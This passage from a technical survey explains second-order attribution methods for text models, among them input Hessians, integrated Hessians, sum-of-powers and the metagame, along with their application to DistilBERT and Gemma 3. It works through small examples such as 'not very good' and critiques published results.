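The input Hessian is the table of second derivatives for all pairs of inputs, calculated at the model's actual input. In the polynomial for "not very good", the entry for "not" and "good" is $-0.9 - 0.2v$, which is −1.1 when "very" is fully present. The entry for "very" and "good" is 0.1, and the entry for "not" and "very" is −0.2. These entries equal the second differences with the third word present because the polynomial is linear in each variable.

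In real networks, the entries of the Hessian vary from input to input. Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that the Hessian recovers the coefficient of a simple product $x_1 x_2$ wherever it is calculated, but that for any other kind of interaction it describes only the point of calculation. They wanted to know which variables interact across a whole dataset, so they combined the Hessians of many inputs. Averaging the absolute values counted noise as interaction, while averaging the signed values let real interactions with opposite signs cancel. They therefore averaged the signed values within clusters of similar inputs, then averaged the absolute values of the results. Explaining a single prediction requires a different method, because there is only one input.

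The Hessian at a single point is least informative where the model is saturated, meaning that its output has levelled off. Suppose a model's output is $-\tanh(3(a+b))$, where $a$ and $b$ are dials for "bad" and "awful" and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. Either word alone gives −0.995, and the two together give −1.000. The second difference is 0.99, but at the actual input, with both dials at 1, the surface is nearly flat and the Hessian entry is 0.0004, so a reader relying on that entry would wrongly conclude that the words hardly interact.

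A classifier's output is also nearly flat when it reports a probability close to 1. Explaining the raw score from which the model computes the probability removes this source of flatness, but not any flatness deeper in the network. *H-Sets* (2026) still uses the input Hessian to find interacting pairs in image classifiers, though it acknowledges that the Hessian can underestimate interactions in some regions. Its rule, as printed, accepts a pair when the signed Hessian entry exceeds a threshold, so it would miss a strongly negative interaction such as the one between "not" and "good".

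### Integrated gradients applied to its own output

Integrated gradients handles flat regions by averaging the slope along the line from the baseline to the input. Janizek and colleagues extend this to pairs of words with a method called integrated Hessians. The score of word $i$ is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients again to explain that score. The resulting score for word $j$ is the contribution of $j$ to the score of $i$.

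For simplicity, treat each word as a single number. The first application gives the usual score $\phi_i(x)$, which is $x_i - x'_i$ times the average slope for $x_i$ along the line. The second application needs the slope of this score with respect to $x_j$. If $x_j$ moves by a small amount, the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line moves by $\alpha$ times that amount, so the derivative gains a factor of $\alpha$:

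$$\frac{\partial \phi_i(x)}{\partial x_j} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha \qquad (i \neq j)$$

Now average this slope along the same line, using $\beta$ for the position. At the point $x' + \beta(x - x')$, the distance $x_i - x'_i$ shrinks to $\beta(x_i - x'_i)$, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to that point is a fraction $\alpha\beta$ of the way to $x$. Multiplying by $x_j - x'_j$, as integrated gradients requires, gives the integrated Hessian:

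$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The position on the line depends only on the product $t = \alpha\beta$, so the double integral is a weighted sum of Hessians along the line, with weight $-t\ln t$ at position $t$. This weight peaks 37% of the way from the baseline to the input and falls to zero at both ends. The score is therefore unaffected by the second derivative at the input, which is the only one the input Hessian uses. In the "bad" and "awful" example, $\Gamma_{ij}$ is 0.40.

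A program replaces the integrals with a sum over sample points. Janizek and colleagues needed fewer than 300 points for each of their problems, and often about 50.

The diagonal terms, where $i = j$, have an extra part. The variable $x_i$ also appears in front of the integral in $\phi_i$, so the product rule adds a first derivative:

$$\Gamma_{ii} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\,d\beta \;+\; (x_i - x'_i)^2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

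with both derivatives taken at $x' + \alpha\beta(x-x')$. The meaning of this term follows from completeness. The contributions to the score of word $i$ must add up to the change in that score between the baseline and the input, and the score is zero at the baseline because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero there. Hence

$$\sum_j \Gamma_{ij} = \phi_i(x), \qquad \sum_i\sum_j \Gamma_{ij} = f(x) - f(x')$$

The diagonal term, which Janizek and colleagues call the main effect, is a word's integrated-gradients score minus its interactions with all the other words. If a word interacts with no other word, its main effect equals its whole score.

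The table of scores is symmetric, so each pair appears in it twice. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) adds the two entries, so its score for a pair is twice as large. Integrated Hessians inherits other properties from integrated gradients. For example, two networks that compute the same function get the same scores even if their weights differ. Methods that derive interactions from the weights of a network's first layer lack this property.

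### The exclusive-or example

The exclusive-or network from the first section is a good test because integrated gradients could not distinguish "both on" from "both off". The simplest function with the right outputs is $f = x + y - 2xy$, which equals 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 at the other two corners. The input here is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

The slope with respect to $x$ is $1 - 2y$, which is $1 - 2\alpha$ on the line between the two points. It falls from 1 to −1 and averages 0. The same holds for $y$, so integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of 0.

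For the interaction, the mixed second derivative is −2 everywhere, and the average of $\alpha\beta$ over both integrals is ¼:

$$\Gamma_{xy} = \Gamma_{yx} = -2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

For the main effects, the second derivative with respect to $x$ alone is zero, so only the first-derivative part remains:

$$\Gamma_{xx} = \Gamma_{yy} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha\beta)\,d\alpha\,d\beta = 1 - \tfrac{2}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

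Each row of the table adds up to the integrated-gradients score of 0. The table shows two positive effects and an interaction that cancels them, whereas for the input (0, 0) every entry is zero. However, turning on $x$ alone raises the output by 1, not ½, and the second difference is −2, while the two interaction entries total only −1. The other half of the interaction is included in the main effects.

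Janizek and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network, with −5.48 for each ordered pair and 5.48 for each main effect. The input Hessian fails in that network because the surface is flat at all four corners, so the Hessian's entries are zero for every possible input. It would have worked on the polynomial. Two models can therefore agree on every real input and still have different second derivatives, so scores based on them depend partly on how a model behaves between real inputs.

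### Two attribution operators in turn

Butler and colleagues derive the same scores more abstractly in their 2025 account of higher-order attribution. They treat attribution to input $i$ as an operator $A_i$, a rule that turns one function into another. Applied to the model $f$, it gives the function $A_i f$, whose value at each input is the integrated-gradients score of $i$. A second-order attribution is two operators applied in turn, $A_i A_j f$. Their order does not matter, just as the order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function. The sum over one index recovers the first-order score, a property they call marginalization:

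$$A_i f = \sum_j A_i A_j f$$

This sum is the same as in integrated Hessians, and the two methods have the same formulas. The scores are hierarchically efficient, as defined in the first section.

The operator view makes some calculations very short. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients with a zero baseline divides a product of powers among its variables in proportion to their exponents. For $-2xy$, each variable gets half. Applying $A_x$ therefore gives $-xy$, and applying $A_y$ to that gives $-\tfrac{1}{2}xy$, which is the −½ found above. In the polynomial for "not very good", each ordered pair gets a quarter of a two-word term and a ninth of the three-word term. Adding up the shares gives this table:

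| | not | very | good | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **not** | −0.45 | −0.02 | −0.25 | −0.72 |
| **very** | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| **good** | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The row sums are the integrated-gradients scores. The pairs have the same order of strength as under the Shapley interaction index, but the two entries for "not" and "good" total only −0.49, compared with −0.97 for Shapley-Taylor. The main effect of "not" is −0.45, although the word alone changes the output by only −0.2.

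The operators also extend to groups of three words. The entry of −0.02 for "not" and "very" comes entirely from the three-word term, which the table cannot show. Applying $A_n$, $A_v$ and $A_g$ in turn gives zero for every term that lacks one of the three words, so a nonzero result means there is a three-word effect. Here the result is −0.007 in all six orders of applying the operators.

Butler and colleagues tested this on 500 noisy samples from a known eight-variable function containing two three-way products and one two-way product. They fitted a statistical model to the samples, and its second- and third-order attributions recovered the function's structure. In a second example, on house prices in Taipei, the distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and the latitude appeared to act jointly. Neither test used text or a neural network.

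### Networks with no second derivative

Many networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, $\max(0, z)$, whose graph is two straight lines joined at a corner. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums has a constant slope within each region of its input space, and the slope changes at the boundaries between regions. The second derivatives are zero inside every region and undefined at the boundaries, so a program that computes them returns zero for every interaction.

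In a piecewise linear function, interactions come from the folds, where the slope changes abruptly. For example, $\max(0,\, x + y - 1)$ with binary inputs is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Its second difference is 1, yet its Hessian is zero everywhere except on the line $x + y = 1$. The derivation of integrated Hessians fails for this function because it moves a derivative inside an integral, which requires the slope to change continuously.

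Janizek and colleagues get round this by replacing each ReLU in the trained network with softplus, a smooth curve of almost the same shape:

$$\text{softplus}_b(z) = \frac{1}{b}\log\bigl(1 + e^{bz}\bigr)$$

The network needs no retraining. The setting $b$ controls how sharp the bend is, and the curve is never more than $0.69/b$ above the ReLU. In the example, the fold becomes a narrow band of strong curvature. As $b$ grows, the integrated Hessian for each ordered pair approaches 0.17 instead of zero. The 2020 preprint by Janizek and colleagues and the 2021 journal version both print the exponent as $-bz$, which is a mistake because that curve would approximate $\max(0, -z)$.

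The correct formula appears in the paper that Janizek and colleagues cite for the replacement, *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019). Dombrowski and colleagues changed images imperceptibly so that a network's explanation of them changed completely, and they needed second derivatives to find the changes. Janizek and colleagues overstate the result when they credit them with proving that softplus barely affects a model's outputs and first-order scores. The theorems limit how curved the smoothed network can be and relate smoothing to averaging over noisy inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues measured the closeness of the explanations, which depends on $b$. For most of their networks they raised $b$ from 10 to 100 during the search, but for DenseNet-121 they had to use 30 to 300, because at smaller values the explanations did not resemble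 those of the original network.

When $b$ is large, the bands of curvature are narrow, and a program must sample the line more finely to detect them. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of sample points that grows with $b^2$. Randomly initialised networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers also needed more points at larger $b$. Anyone using the method on a ReLU network therefore has to compromise between explaining the original model and calculating the scores accurately. This compromise is unnecessary for DistilBERT, which uses a smooth function called GELU in place of ReLU.

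### From embedding numbers to word pairs

The formulas so far treat a word as one number, but a language model represents it by an embedding of several hundred. Janizek and colleagues compute a score for every pair of numbers and add up the scores that belong to the same two words:

$$\Gamma_{\text{word } i,\;\text{word } j} = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} \Gamma_{ik,\,jl}$$

where $k$ and $l$ run over the numbers in the two embeddings. Completeness survives the addition. Interactions between two numbers in the same embedding become part of that word's main effect, which makes sense, since they are not interactions between words.

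DistilBERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, so a 20-word sentence has 15,360 inputs and a Hessian with about 236 million entries. The word scores don't require the whole Hessian $H$. Let $u_i$ be a vector as long as the input, with the difference between word $i$ and its baseline in that word's positions and zeros elsewhere. The sum over $k$ and $l$ requires only $u_i^\top H u_j$ at each sample point. Software can compute $H u_j$ without forming $H$, in a small multiple of the time a gradient takes. A 20-word sentence requires 20 of these products at each point, one per word. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) use such products in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* because forming the full Hessian of a large language model is infeasible.

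Janizek and colleagues used the embedding of the padding token as the baseline. Along the straight line from this baseline to the real text, all the word embeddings change together. The method therefore runs the model on blends of padding and word embeddings, which correspond to no text, and never on a text with only some words missing, such as "not _ good". The weights peak about a third of the way from padding to the words, so the scores depend heavily on how the model treats blends near that point.

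### Evidence from sentences

*Explaining Explanations* offers only example sentences as evidence about text. Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences, and it classified 90.7% of the validation sentences correctly. A convolutional network trained from scratch on the same data reached 82%.

In the first section's example, "this movie was not bad", the sizes of the two models' interactions are more informative than the signs. The published plot's scale runs to 0.4 for DistilBERT but only to 0.0015 for the convolutional network. With values that small, all 20 entries for pairs of different words could together change the convolutional network's output by at most about 0.03. If the two models' outputs are on comparable scales, the convolutional network was doing little more than adding up separate word effects, and the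 signs of its interactions mean little. Part of the difference could be an artefact, because the convolutional network also takes maximums over neighbouring positions, which create sharp bends that replacing ReLU does not smooth.

Other examples are easier to interpret. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", DistilBERT gave "painfully" a negative score but had a large positive interaction between "painfully" and "funny". In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", each adjective interacted negatively with "movie" but positively with the other adjectives. Janizek and colleagues attribute this to saturation. With "bad" as the only adjective, the model was 99.81% confident that the phrase was negative, and adding the other three raised its confidence only to 99.84%.

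Tsang and colleagues use the same sentence to argue against integrated Hessians, because a positive score for "bad" and "awful" is confusing as an explanation of a negative review. Janizek and colleagues reply that Tsang and colleagues score a group of words by its total contribution, not by the interaction within it. The reply is correct, but the objection still matters for anyone who shows these scores to readers. A tree needs the interaction to decide which words to join and the total contribution to label the resulting group.

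Some of DistilBERT's interactions made no obvious sense. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the training data may cover too few combinations of words, or that the model has learned effects that depend on three or more words, which pairwise scores cannot capture. The unnatural blends along the path could also be a cause. A few chosen sentences are not enough to determine which explanation is correct or how often the scores are right.

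### Evidence from simulated data

The quantitative tests used artificial data, where the true interactions were known. In the main test, each example had 10 random numbers as inputs, and the label was a weighted sum of 20 of the 45 possible pairwise interactions. The task had five versions, each with a different kind of interaction, such as the product of two inputs or their maximum. A small neural network learned to predict the labels almost perfectly.

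Janizek and colleagues then adapted a test called remove-and-retrain, which normally deletes the inputs that a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much worse it gets. Deleting two inputs would also delete their separate effects, so the researchers instead multiplied the chosen interaction's term in the label by random noise. A method that finds the strongest interactions first should make the error rise fastest. Integrated Hessians outperformed the input Hessian, Archipelago's detector and two other approximate methods on all five kinds of interaction, and did about as well as sampled versions of the two Shapley indices. In the preprint, the researchers claimed that Integrated Hessians beat all existing methods. In the journal version, they limited the claim to approximate methods, which the results support.

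The test shows that the method can rank pairs correctly when a model contains only simple pairwise effects, but interactions in sentences are much more complex. On the artificial data, averaging over many baselines drawn from the training set also worked better than using any single baseline. The text examples used only one baseline, the padding token.

In a timing comparison, Janizek and colleagues explained 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network with 128 units per layer. With 500 input features, a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples. Integrated Hessians took a small fraction of that time. It was slower than several approximate methods when there were few features, but faster when there were many, because graphics processors can compute many second derivatives in parallel. This matters for text because a sentence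 has few words to mask but thousands of embedding numbers to differentiate. For a 20-word sentence, integrated Hessians with 256 sample points, the number used for the text examples, requires 5,120 Hessian products, each of which takes more computation than one of Archipelago's 422 model runs.

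## Splitting one word's score into the influence of other words

In the integrated-Hessians table for "not very good", "good" has a main effect of 0.43, although the word alone raises the output by 0.60. Other methods split the word's total score of 0.23 differently. One of them, the metagame, can split the scores of any first-order method.

### What hierarchical efficiency requires

Baniecki and colleagues prove that several existing methods are hierarchically efficient, meaning that a word's own contribution and those of the other words add up to its first-order score. Integrated Hessians is one of them, as the row sums in the previous section showed.

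For Shapley interactions, each pair of words has one score, and each word receives half of it. The Shapley-Taylor index divides the Möbius coefficient of a group of $s$ words equally among the group's $s(s-1)/2$ pairs, so half of one pair's share is $1/(s(s-1))$ of the coefficient. Each word belongs to $s-1$ of the pairs and receives $1/s$ of the coefficient in total, which is its share under the Shapley value. The Shapley-Taylor index is therefore hierarchically efficient. The faithful Shapley index is too, as is the Shapley interaction index once the single-word scores have the correction described earlier.

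| How the score of "good" splits | Good itself | From "not" | From "very" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.43 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Shapley-Taylor, pairs halved | 0.60 | −0.48 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Faithful Shapley, pairs halved | 0.63 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Every row adds up to the same total before rounding, so we can't use hierarchical efficiency to decide which row is right. Even a method that credited "good" with the whole 0.23 and the other two words with nothing would satisfy it. To be informative, a split also has to separate a word's effect on its own from its effect in combination with other words, and only the Shapley-Taylor row gives "good" the 0.60 that the model outputs for that word by itself.

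### Interactions that leak into main effects

Baniecki and colleagues show the problem with integrated Hessians on the function $f = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$, with a baseline of zero. The first input alone contributes $x_1$. The second alone contributes nothing, because the product $I = x_1 x_2^2$ is zero whenever $x_1$ is.

Integrated gradients divides a product in proportion to the exponents, so it gives $I/3$ to the first input and $2I/3$ to the second. Integrated Hessians then divides each of these shares again in the same proportion:

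| | Main effect | From the other input | First-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $x_1 + I/9$ | $2I/9$ | $x_1 + I/3$ |
| $x_2$ | $4I/9$ | $2I/9$ | $2I/3$ |

Five ninths of the interaction is assigned to the main effects. A reader of this table would conclude that $x_2$ contributes 0.44 by itself when both inputs are 1. The same misassignment explains the exclusive-or result in the previous section, where the main effects were ½ although each input alone contributes 1.

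Applying the Shapley value twice has the same defect. In the invented review, the first round gives "good" a score for every version of the text that contains it: 0.60 alone, 0.15 with "not", 0.75 with "very" and 0.23 with both. If "good" is absent, its score is 0. The second round adds the words, including "good" itself, in random order and records how this score changes. When "good" arrives last, its score jumps from 0 to 0.23, and the method credits the whole jump to "good", including the part that is due to "not". Averaged over the six orders, the credit to "good" is 0.43, the same as for integrated Hessians.

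This construction predates its use on neural networks. Kjell Hausken and Matthias Mohr defined the value of one player to another in a 2001 game theory paper, and Baniecki and colleagues prove that this definition is the Shapley value applied twice.

These methods violate a requirement stated by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. They call a function a pure interaction of a group of inputs if it depends on all of them and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. A pairwise method should assign a pure interaction of two inputs only to that pair. The product $x_1 x_2^2$ is a pure interaction, so its main effects should be zero.

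Their simplest fix calculates the effects of single inputs and pairs directly from masked outputs, subtracts them from the model, and applies integrated Hessians to the remainder. Pair effects then no longer leak into main effects, but effects of three or more inputs still do. In the review, "good" would still receive a ninth of the three-word coefficient of −0.2, making its main effect 0.58.

### Sum-of-powers

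Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also proposed the other repair, called sum-of-powers. It sets each input's main effect to the output for that input alone minus the output for the baseline, so the main effect includes no interactions with other inputs. It then divides the rest among pairs of inputs.

The name describes how the method divides a product of powers. Each pair of variables receives a share proportional to the sum of its two exponents. For $x_1 x_2 x_3^2$, the pairs have exponent sums of 2, 3 and 3, so they receive 2/8, 3/8 and 3/8 of the product. For $x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$, the only pair receives all of $I$, and the main effects are $x_1$ and 0, as they should be.

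To get these shares from a network, which is not a product of powers, the method keeps input $i$ present and recalculates its integrated-gradients score with different sets of other inputs masked. It then takes Shapley values of the changes in that score. The method doesn't use second derivatives, so it works on ReLU networks without smoothing them.

### The metagame

Baniecki and colleagues noticed that the same recipe works with any first-order method. Choose a word $i$ and keep it in the text. The other words are the players of a game, and the payoff for a set $S$ of them is the score of word $i$ when only $S$ and $i$ are present:

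$$\nu_i(S) = \phi_i(S \cup \{i\})$$

The influence of word $j$ on word $i$, which they call a meta-attribution, is the Shapley value of $j$ in this game:

$$\varphi_{j \to i} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl[\phi_i(S \cup \{i,j\}) - \phi_i(S \cup \{i\})\bigr]$$

The word's own part is the payoff with no players, $\varphi_{i \to i} = \phi_i(\{i\})$. Shapley values add up to the difference between the payoff with all players and the payoff with none, so the parts always add up to the score of word $i$ in the full text.

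With Shapley values as the first-order scores, "good" scores 0.60 on its own, and the other two words can be added in two orders. If "not" is added first, the score falls by 0.45 to 0.15, and "very" then raises it by 0.08. If "very" is added first, the score rises by 0.15 to 0.75, and "not" then lowers it by 0.52. Averaging the two orders gives −0.485 for "not" and 0.115 for "very", which add to the initial 0.60 to make 0.23. The explanation shows that the model treats "good" as strongly favourable and that "not" cancels most of the effect.

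The result is identical to the Shapley-Taylor row in the first table. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this always happens when the first-order scores are Shapley values. The two directions between a pair of words are then equal, and each is half of the Shapley-Taylor score. If the first-order scores are integrated gradients, the two directions add up to the sum-of-powers score. So for these two methods, the metagame mostly reorganises known quantities. It is useful in practice for first-order methods that had no second-order version, such as those based on attention.

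One drawback is that the first-order method has to run on many masked texts. Baniecki and colleagues calculate exact values when there are fewer than 20 players and estimate them from a sample of subsets for longer texts. The scores also have the masking problems described earlier, even when the first-order method is a gradient method that needs no masked text on its own.

### When the two directions differ

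Directional scores make intuitive sense. "Very" means little without "good", while "good" keeps most of its meaning without "very", so "very" seems to depend more on "good" than the reverse. The second difference is symmetric, so it cannot represent this.

The metagame can show some of the inequality between two words even when they influence each other equally. "Very" and "good" each contribute 0.12 to the other's score, but "good" also has 0.60 of its own, while "very" has nothing of its own. The score of 0.08 for "very" consists of 0.12 from "good" and −0.03 from "not". A list of pair scores would not show this difference because it leaves out the words' own parts.

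The two directions differ only if the first-order method divides joint effects unequally. In $x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$, the metagame on integrated gradients gives $I/3$ for the influence of $x_2$ on $x_1$ and $2I/3$ for the influence of $x_1$ on $x_2$, which are the shares of $I$ that integrated gradients gives to $x_1$ and $x_2$. The metagame on gradient times input gives $I$ and $2I$. Those scores add up to more than the output because gradient times input counts the product once for each of its three factors.

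Whether an unequal division is informative depends on the function. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ with both inputs at 2, the Shapley value divides the output equally, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to the first input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the unequal division much fairer. For inputs such as temperature or price, the exponent describes how the output responds as the quantity grows. A word, however, is either in the text or not, and the values in between are only blends of embeddings. A difference between the two directions in a language model may therefore reflect those blends more than which word modifies which. The two directions are equal for the polynomial for "not very good", where every exponent is 1.

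### Earlier directional measures

Two earlier measures were designed to infer the direction of influence between words from masked outputs alone. Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, take the orders in which word $j$ is added before word $i$ and average how much the presence of $j$ changes the effect of adding $i$. For "you might not buy the ideas", which BERT classified as negative, they report that "might" influences "not" more than "not" influences "might", and explain that "might" conveys little by itself.

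Their formula cannot support this reading. It averages the second difference, which is the same in both directions, with weights that depend only on the number of words in the context. For "not" and "good" in the invented review, it gives −0.52 both ways. An exact calculation would always give equal results in both directions for two single words, so the differences in their graphs presumably come from estimating each direction with a separate random sample of 500 draws.

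Lu and colleagues also used their graphs to rank words and then removed the top 20% from each text. With RoBERTa on film reviews, this lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.43 on average, compared with 0.13 for the best of five rival methods. The advantage depended heavily on how they replaced missing words while computing the scores. The drop was 0.43 when they used random words from the training data, but only 0.17 when they used padding tokens. The test evaluates the ranking of single words, not whether the directions in the graphs are correct.

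The bivariate Shapley value, from *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (2023), does differ between directions. It is the Shapley value of word $j$ in a game where the model's output is set to zero whenever word $i$ is absent. In the review, it is −0.62 for the influence of "not" on "good" and −0.12 for the influence of "good" on "not".

Much of that difference does not come from interaction. The calculation gives half the average effect of word $j$ when word $i$ is present, which includes any effect $j$ has regardless of $i$. In a purely additive model, where no word affects any other, every word would still appear to influence every other word by half of its own effect. Baniecki and colleagues make the same objection with their two-variable function, where half of the individual effect of $x_1$ is counted as an influence on $x_2$ even when the interaction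 is zero.

### Relevance propagation through attention

For language models, Baniecki and colleagues mainly apply the metagame to AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that relevance propagation starts with the model's raw score for a prediction and passes it backward through the network. Each type of layer has its own rule for dividing the relevance it receives, and the rules aim to keep the total constant across layers. AttnLRP adds rules for attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the method as input times gradient, with modified gradients at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation layers. One backward pass therefore scores every token.

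Unlike integrated gradients, relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) demonstrates this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. A network that multiplies 3 by 4 and then multiplies the result by 2 gives relevance 12 to the input 2 and 6 to each of the others. Changing the order of multiplication changes which input gets 12.

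The directions of influence in the metagame share this dependence. In the network that multiplies 3 by 4 first, the input 3 has an influence of 6 on the input 2, while the input 2 has an influence of 3 on the input 3. In a network that multiplies 2 by 3 first, both influences are 3. The order of multiplication therefore determines whether the two directions differ, even though the output is 24 either way. This is acceptable if the aim is to describe how a particular network arrives at its output, but it would be a mistake to treat the direction as a fact about the words.

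Baniecki and colleagues trained a 760-parameter transformer to add and subtract whole numbers between −9 and 9. They also trained it to recognise a mask token, so that its masked outputs are meaningful. A minus sign with no number after it should have no main effect, since the missing number could be positive or negative, but integrated Hessians gives it one. On an input that subtracts −5, the metagame on AttnLRP gives the minus sign a contribution of 5.38 to the score of −5, and gives −5 a contribution of −1.95 to the score of the minus sign. The two contributions differ in size and sign, whereas they would be equal with Shapley values in place of AttnLRP.

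### The Gemma 3 experiment

The experiment on large language models used eight versions of Google's Gemma 3, a pretrained and an instruction-tuned model at each of four sizes (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters). The models answered 21 prompts on subjects such as recipes, contracts, radiology and computer code. Baniecki and colleagues calculated AttnLRP scores for each of up to 100 generated tokens and averaged the results. Only the prompt tokens were players. The program sampled $32(d-1)$ subsets for a prompt of $d$ tokens, or 1,568 for a prompt of 50.

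One prompt asked whether a recipe with honey butter would suit a vegan guest. AttnLRP alone ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest. The metagame also showed a strong influence of "honey" on "butter" and of "is" on "vegan". In a radiology report that found no pulmonary embolism, "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", while "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". Repeated words, such as two occurrences of "market", sometimes had negative interactions, which suggests redundancy. Some of the strongest pairs were less interesting, such as "class" and "ify", which interacted because the tokenizer had split "classify" in two.

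People had marked two to four interacting pairs in each prompt, such as negations and words that change each other's connotations. Baniecki and colleagues measured recall, the share of these interactions that AttnLRP and its metagame version detected. They present the recall as curves and give no summary figures. They found no significant differences between model sizes, but the pretrained models differed from the instruction-tuned ones. They attribute this to the pretrained models not understanding some prompts.

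Recall of human-labelled pairs measures plausibility. If a model ignored a negation, a faithful method would find no interaction there, and its recall would be lower as a result. Baniecki and colleagues describe the language-model analysis as an illustration on a few example prompts. They say a rigorous comparison would also need tests of faithfulness, such as inserting or deleting pairs of tokens and measuring how the output changes.

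Their numerical evidence is stronger for models that match images with captions. They combined photographs of up to four objects and tested whether a method could link each word to the right object. For the model CLIP, an attention-based first-order method scored 0.77 with one object but only 0.25 with four. The metagame version scored 0.84 with one object and 0.90 with four, and changing the type of mask altered its results by at most 0.05. In these tests, the method recovered known links between words and parts of an image, which is easier than finding the interactions within a prompt.

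The metagame returns a table with a row and a column for every token, not a tree over the text. A tree-building algorithm could use the table to choose which words to join, most simply by adding the scores for the two directions of each pair, but the table has no score for a phrase such as "very good".

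## Scoring a phrase as a unit

The simplest way to score the node for "very good" in the tree for "not very good" is to add up its word scores. The Shapley values for "very" and "good" add up to 0.32, and adding the −0.72 for "not" gives −0.40 for the whole review. Joining words this way adds no information beyond the word scores in any tree, however the words are grouped. The additive model from the first section, which has the same Shapley values but no interactions, would get an identical tree.

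Adding up word scores also biases a phrase's score towards the sentiment of the whole text. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) looked for film reviews containing a phrase, between one and two thirds of the text, whose sentiment was opposite to that of the review. When they added up the integrated-gradients scores within each phrase, 87% of the favourable phrases received an unfavourable score.

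Two other obvious choices are to run the model on "very good" alone, which gives 0.9, and to mask "very good" in the review and record the change, which gives −0.4 − (−0.2) = −0.2. The same phrase in the same review can therefore score 0.9, 0.32 or −0.2, depending on how the method handles "not".

### Non-additivity and context independence

Jin and colleagues set two requirements for the score $\phi(p, x)$ of a phrase $p$ in a text $x$. The first is non-additivity, which means that the score can't simply be the sum of the scores of the phrase's words. The second is context independence, which means that the score stays the same when the rest of the text changes, so $\phi(p, x) = \phi(p, \tilde{x})$ for any other text $\tilde{x}$ that contains $p$.

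Taken literally, non-additivity is too strong a requirement, because in a model that adds up separate word effects, the sum is the correct score for a phrase. A sensible version would require only that the score can differ from the sum when the words interact.

Context independence is more debatable. Jin and colleagues derive it from the purpose of a tree, which is to show what changes when two phrases combine. That change is the score of the combined phrase minus the scores of its two parts, so neither part's score should already include the effect of the other. If "good" were scored −0.2, its leave-one-out score in the review, the leaf's score would already include the effect of the negation, and the top join would show little change.

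This argument supports only part of the requirement. To measure what happens when "very" joins "good", a method has to score each word without the other, but it can leave "not" in place. The join then contributes 0.1 instead of 0.3. Both numbers are correct, but 0.1 measures what "very" added to "good" in this review, while 0.3 measures how the model treats "very good" on its own. Jin and colleagues extend the requirement to the whole context because a phrase in a tree built from the bottom up may later join with any of the other words.

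A context-independent score leaves out a phrase's role in the particular sentence, which may be exactly what a reader wants explained. A score of 0.6 for "good", for example, does not show whether the word helped or hurt a given review. The problem is worse for words with several meanings. "Cheap" is favourable before "and delicious lunch" and unfavourable before "joke", so a single score for both uses can only be a compromise. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement turns the explanation of one prediction partly into a description of the model's average behaviour, and they suggest using other kinds of explanation alongside it.

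The requirement is easier to defend within a tree, because larger phrases include more of the context. "Cheap" gets a compromise score at the bottom, but "cheap joke" has its own node one level up. This works well when the words that determine a word's meaning are close to it. If they are at the other end of a long sentence, a tree of unbroken spans includes them only near the top, in a phrase with dozens of other words.

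### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues were already trying to isolate what a phrase contributes by itself. Their method, contextual decomposition, follows the phrase through the network and splits every internal number into two parts:

$$h = \beta + \gamma$$

Here $\beta$ comes only from the phrase, and $\gamma$ is everything that involves other words, including their interactions with the phrase. Multiplying the network's final $\beta$ by the output weights $W$ gives the phrase's score, $W\beta$, which is a contribution to the raw output from which the model computes its probabilities.

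They designed the method for LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which were the standard text models before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a memory, the cell state $c_t$, which it updates at each word:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

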